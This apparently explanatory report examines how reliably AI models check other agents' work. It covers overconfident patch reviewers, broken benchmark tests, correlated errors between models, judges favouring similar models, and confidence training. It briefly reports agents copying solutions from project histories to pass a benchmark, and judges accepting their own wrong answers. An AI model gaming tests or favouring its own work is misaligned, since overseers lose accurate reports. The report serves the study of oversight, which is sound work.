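The predictions before the work and after the bug search come from adding the published overconfidence to the success rates. Ordinary reviews overestimated success by 38 percentage points for GPT, 55 for Gemini and 34 for Claude. Across all models and methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%.

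The reviewers were also little better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. The AUROC figures are imprecise because there were so few successes. The 95% interval for GPT's ordinary review runs from 0.46 to 0.70, so the data are compatible with either no discrimination or a modest amount.

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before the work than after an ordinary review, although they had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant on its own. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. Before adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, for example, one agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the setting's exact name in the underlying software was uncertain. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

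Estimates of the chance of success fell as the work went on, for both successful and failed attempts. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. Over the same period, the expected calibration error (ECE) improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but the AUROC, which measures how well the estimates distinguish successes from failures, declined from 0.62 to 0.52.

### Asking for bugs and recalibrating

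Asking the reviewer to find bugs sometimes led it to a real fault. In one task, an agent had to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book, and it added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-seeking reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch did fail. A bug search cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review.

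Lowering an overconfident reviewer's estimates improves its calibration, even if the reviewer has learned nothing about the patch. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how far the estimates fell for successes and for failures. GPT's fell by 0.11 on successes and 0.12 on failures, so the bug search lowered its estimates almost equally for both. Gemini's fell by 0.05 and 0.18, and Claude's by 0.08 and 0.16. The larger drops on failures suggest that the search gave Gemini and Claude some new information, but neither difference is statistically significant.

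Recalibration can lower confidence without another review. A method called Platt scaling uses past results to fit a curve

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}},$$

where $s$ is the reviewer's original estimate, $p$ is the corrected one, and $a$ and $b$ are chosen to match the known outcomes. For GPT, this reduced the ECE of the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 from the bug search. But as long as $a$ is positive, the patches stay in the same order and the AUROC stays at 0.58. An ECE of 0.01 is what one would expect if the curve moved nearly every estimate close to 35%. Recalibration would tell an engineer how many of the 100 patches to expect to fail, but not which ones.

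### How much of the gap faulty tests could explain

If a benchmark fails a good patch by mistake, a reviewer that predicted success wasn't wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An agent-assisted audit flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and a review with five engineers per task flagged 34.1%. In many of the broken tasks, the tests require details that the instructions never mention. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes tests that require the class names the original programmer used.

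Kaddour and colleagues drew their tasks at random, so about 30 of the 100 may have been broken. The table shows how much accounting for this could reduce the gap between predicted and actual success.

| Assumption about 30 broken tasks | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them affected the result | 38 points | 55 points | 34 points |
| All failed, but patches were good as often as on sound tasks | 23 points | 46 points | 22 points |
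| All failed, and every patch was good | 8 points | 25 points | 4 points |

In the middle row, GPT solved 35 of 70 sound tasks, so the estimate of its true success rate rises from 35% to 50%. The last row is an upper bound on the effect. In that row, only Gemini still has a large gap, and Claude's gap disappears if the engineers' figure of 34.1% is used.

That bound is very generous because it assumes that the agents wrote a good patch for every broken task, including tasks with misleading instructions. Patches can also pass broken tasks. By the time of the audit, the leading model was passing 80.3% of the public set. If at least 27.4% of the tasks are broken, that model must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 7.7% of the whole set.

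Some faults make the success rate look too high. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature let incomplete patches pass, and the engineers named this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis caught some models copying solutions from the projects' histories. The LessWrong post counts only tasks made unsolvable by ambiguity or narrow tests, and puts them at 15% to 24%. Even if the patches for the full 24% were good, the gaps would still be 14, 31 and 10 points.

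Faulty grading would also hide some of the reviewers' ability to tell good patches from bad. If 30 of GPT's 65 failed patches were really good, and the reviewer rated them like other good patches, the true AUROC would be

$$0.5+\frac{0.58-0.5}{35/65}\approx0.65.$$

The same correction gives about 0.58 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Under extreme assumptions, faulty tests could therefore explain much of the overconfidence, but these models would still not be good reviewers.

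Newer models may not show the same overconfidence. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A reviewer that predicted 73% success for the latest model's patches would be underconfident. The higher pass rate doesn't show whether newer reviewers can identify the remaining failures.

### How much a second checker adds

If one checker misses too many faults, an obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose that 64% of an agent's results are good, as in the CAD tests with a single reply. A checker catches 80% of the faulty results and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. The share of accepted work that is good rises to

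$$\frac{0.64\times0.95}{0.64\times0.95+0.36\times0.20}=\frac{0.608}{0.680}\approx89\%.$$

Now add a second checker with the same error rates, and accept only what both approve. If their errors are independent, the result is

$$\frac{0.64\times0.95^2}{0.64\times0.95^2+0.36\times0.20^2}=\frac{0.5776}{0.5920}\approx98\%.$$

If the second checker always gives the same verdict as the first, the figure stays at 89%. Real checkers fall somewhere between this case and full independence. If the two checkers' errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both miss a fault is $0.04+0.16\rho$, and the probability that both pass a good result is $0.9025+0.0475\rho$.

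| Correlation between errors | Faults that both miss | Accepted work that is good | Good work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 98% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 95% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 93% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 89% | 5% |

Several independent checkers catch more faults than one does, but they also reject more good work. Whether using several is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how much effort a check takes.

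### How often models make the same errors

Models from different companies often learn from similar data, so their errors may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard whose multiple-choice questions each have three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

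Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. A judge that compares each answer with its own will approve any error it shares. If such a judge also gets half of the worker's missed questions wrong, and gives the same answer as the worker on 60% of that half, it approves 30% of the worker's errors. Kim and colleagues found that judges of this kind overrated models less accurate than themselves.

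Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make two models that both answered correctly appear to share an error.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, their similarity is

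$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would. Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

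Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar errors. They warn that people may rely more on AI checkers just as the checkers' errors become more alike. The models they tested date from early 2025 or before, and their measurements of similarity, like those of Kim and colleagues, mostly come from multiple-choice questions. These measurements show that models share errors, but not how often two AI reviewers miss the same fault in a design or a program.

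The review experiment showed a similar pattern. Three matching verdicts were poor evidence of success, whether the models predicted the outcome before the work or searched the patches for bugs. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed in 87% of cases when predicting whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of these agreements were correct. When the models searched for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of those agreements were correct.

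### Choosing a different model as the checker

A checker may be especially poor at spotting its own errors. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which of six models had written them. They were consistently more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. But Kaddour and colleagues found no such pattern across models in a smaller test of 25 tasks. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches also passed more often in the main experiment, so bias alone doesn't explain either result.

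Song (2026) ran a more direct test in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planting 150 errors in a set of 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts. The reviewers were GPT-5.4, two Gemini 2.5 models and Claude Opus 4.6, which had most likely written the material.

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Both by the model that wrote the work | 42.7% |
| One by that model and one by a model from another developer | 56.7% |

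Different models found partly different errors. Both reviews caught 52% of the errors that either one caught when the same model did both, and 37% to 46% when two different models did. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, scored no higher than the writer's own model.

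In Song's study, reviewing the work in a fresh session, where the model couldn't see the conversation that produced it, made no significant difference. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one. These comparisons need replication because the study has one author and no peer review, the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one run of doubtful origin.

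Models that work from memory may all miss the same faults. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check whether citations are real, found 30 invented citations that two models missed. It suggests looking these up in an external database. A third model would help only if it recognised them as invented, whereas a lookup can show that the database doesn't list a publication.

### The argument that a model cannot check hard tasks

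The experiments above show that model reviewers often fail, but they don't show that any failure is unavoidable. *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that some failures are unavoidable because a model can do only a limited amount of computation. The argument has five steps.

1. To produce one token from an input of $N$ tokens, a model performs about $N^2d$ operations, where $d$ is the length of the vectors it uses. The content of the input makes no difference.
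2. Some tasks need more operations than this. Listing every string of $k$ tokens from a set of $n$ takes about $n^k$ steps.
3. Nobody can complete a task in fewer steps than it requires, so the model will give a wrong answer or be right only by luck.
4. Checking a result is often at least as hard as producing it. To confirm that a route through 20 cities is the shortest by trying every alternative, one would have to compare about $6\times10^{16}$ routes.
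5. A second agent with the same limit therefore can't reliably check the first agent's work on such tasks.

The third step is sound, since a process can't do more work than it has steps for. But it is difficult to show that a particular task exceeds the limit. Sikka and Sikka rely on the time-hierarchy theorem, which proves that some problems need more time than others. The theorem doesn't show that every problem with a known $n^3$ method needs $n^3$ steps, because someone may find a faster one.

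One of the paper's examples, matrix multiplication, has a problem. Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices by the ordinary method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. If both matrices are in the prompt, it contains at least $2n^2$ tokens, and according to the first step of the argument, the model performs at least $(2n^2)^2d=4n^4d$ operations. That is more than $n^3$, so the limit doesn't rule out the task. The model may still get it wrong for other reasons.

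The limit also applies to a single token. A reasoning model that writes $T$ tokens repeats the calculation $T$ times, so the total computation grows with $T$. Sikka and Sikka reply that each repetition has the same limit and that token budgets are far too small for many hard tasks. But a limit on each repetition doesn't limit the total, and the token budget is a practical constraint that developers can raise. Even a larger budget will be too small for tasks whose required computation grows exponentially.

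### When checking is easier than solving

The fourth step matters most for verification, and it fails for many tasks. Checking the length of a given route through 20 cities takes 20 additions. Only checking that no shorter route exists is hard, and even that is much easier than the example suggests. Sikka and Sikka exclude all shortcuts, but dynamic programming, a standard method, finds the shortest route in about 400 million steps, which takes a computer seconds.

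Matrix multiplication shows the difference more clearly. A program can check whether $AB=C$ by picking a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and comparing $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. For $n \times n$ matrices, this takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, instead of the $n^3$ needed to compute $AB$ by the standard method. If $C$ is wrong, one comparison misses the error with probability at most one half, so 20 comparisons with independently chosen vectors all miss it less than once in a million. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in the 1970s.

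Even when a task is easier to check in principle, a model may not check it well. Kaddour and colleagues cite several studies in which models failed to correct or verify their own reasoning, and the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' own work barely beat chance.

Tools weaken the argument further. An agent can run programs that do calculations outside the language model. For example, it can have a geometry kernel measure a part or a solver compare routes, and the model then only has to choose the right calculation and read the result. Sikka and Sikka state their theorem for agents as well as models, but in their proof they count only the model's own operations. They acknowledge that composite systems may overcome the limits and that several models working together can do more than one model alone.

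Some properties may take too long for anyone to check exhaustively, such as whether a large program is free of faults in every possible state. This limit also applies to conventional software and human engineers, and it has little to do with the errors seen in practice. Counting a list takes only one step per item, yet Claude Fable 5 lost count after about 317.

### Training an agent to predict failure

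Instead of adding a checker, a developer could train an agent to give more accurate warnings. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state its confidence at every step of a task and rewarded it according to whether the whole attempt succeeded. With $c$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the reward is

$$r=1-(c-Y)^2.$$

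If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is $1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c=p$. The agent therefore gains nothing by overstating its confidence.

In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, four versions of this training reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that improvement came from the agent learning that success was rare, since its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The agent also got better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones, as the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The training didn't reduce the agent's success rate.

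Hathidara then compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which controls for task difficulty. In this comparison, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable improvement. The agent had learned which tasks it tended to fail, but not which of its attempts at a given task would fail. In TextWorld, another set of text games, there was some sign early in the attempts of learning to tell which would fail.

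This kind of confidence would help a manager decide which jobs to give an agent. It would help less with choosing between two finished attempts at the same job. The model is also small, so the result may not carry over to a large coding agent.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, left the agent unchanged and trained a separate program on the agent's token probabilities over whole runs. The program reduces each run to 48 numbers, such as how much the probabilities vary within and between steps, and combines them into one confidence estimate. On HLE, a set of very difficult exam questions, these estimates had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.66 for stated confidence, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

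The gain in discrimination was larger on the factual questions of SimpleQA (from 0.66 to 0.75) and the science questions of GPQA (from 0.59 to 0.71). The method works only with models that expose their token probabilities. A language model labeled the successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked, so some of the training data is probably wrong.

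### Measurements, proofs and tests

An external measurement checks an agent's work without relying on a model's judgement. In the CAD tests, measure-then-claim gave agents the dimensions of their parts and raised claim precision from 64% to 96%. An agent's description of a part doesn't affect what a geometry kernel measures. However, the kernel measures only what somebody specifies, so it won't detect a missing requirement.

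A formal proof can cover every input, while a test covers only the inputs its author chose. The programmer or a model writes a precondition, which must be true when the program starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Each loop also needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass. A verifier then tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input the precondition allows.

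The proof shows only that the code satisfies the postcondition, so it is of little use if the postcondition is too weak. Suppose a function has to count the bolts in a parts list, and the postcondition says that the result lies between zero and the length of the list. A function that always returns zero satisfies this, so the verifier will accept it even though the count is wrong for every list that contains a bolt.

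Models can now write these statements with correct syntax. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that 27% of GPT-4's attempts contained syntax errors, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. A verifier catches such errors immediately, but it can't detect that a postcondition is too weak. The researchers looked for weak postconditions by combining the models' statements with human-written solutions, but warn that they may have missed some. Someone without a human-written solution would need another way to check the postcondition, such as testing whether it rejects outputs known to be wrong.

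Tests can also reject good work because they demand a particular class name, or accept incomplete work because they cover only half of a feature, as the audit of SWE-bench Pro showed. Incomplete tests are more dangerous for someone who delegates without looking at the result, because the incomplete work passes. They may also be harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's engineers named insufficient coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted audit.

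If the same agent writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. An agent that reads "within 5 mm" as "within 50 mm" could write a wrong program and a test that the program passes. The tests for Bun avoided this problem because people had written them for the old version, years before the port.

### When people trust the checker

A person can review the verification agent's verdict but may rely on it too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An engineer who sees that an AI reviewer has approved a change may read the code less carefully, which makes the two reviews less independent.

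In the earlier example, suppose the engineer is as good as the first checker, catching 80% of faults with 5% false alarms, but reads only half of the approved results and accepts the rest. Then 12% of all faults get past both, and 93% of the accepted work is good instead of 98%. Two checkers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would give the same result.

Kaddour and colleagues argue that overconfident reviewers are a reason to keep people involved, especially in important decisions, but didn't test how people respond to an AI reviewer's estimate. The figures from the company that He and colleagues studied are also inconclusive, because they don't show how carefully people read the changes they approved.

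Careful human checking is also slow and imperfect. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 hours of skilled work to label 2,458 cases, or roughly 12 minutes per case. Two groups independently labelled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them. Measured against the final labels, human annotators averaged 90.5% on the coding logs and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4%. A human reviewer therefore isn't necessarily much more accurate than a good model, but may catch different faults.

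To avoid over-relying on the automated analysis, the engineers in OpenAI's audit judged each task from the instructions, the tests and the reference solution before they looked at that analysis. A company could do the same by hiding the AI reviewer's verdict until the human reviewer has recorded an opinion. It could also plant known faults in some changes, as Song did, and count how many its reviewers find with and without seeing the AI verdict.
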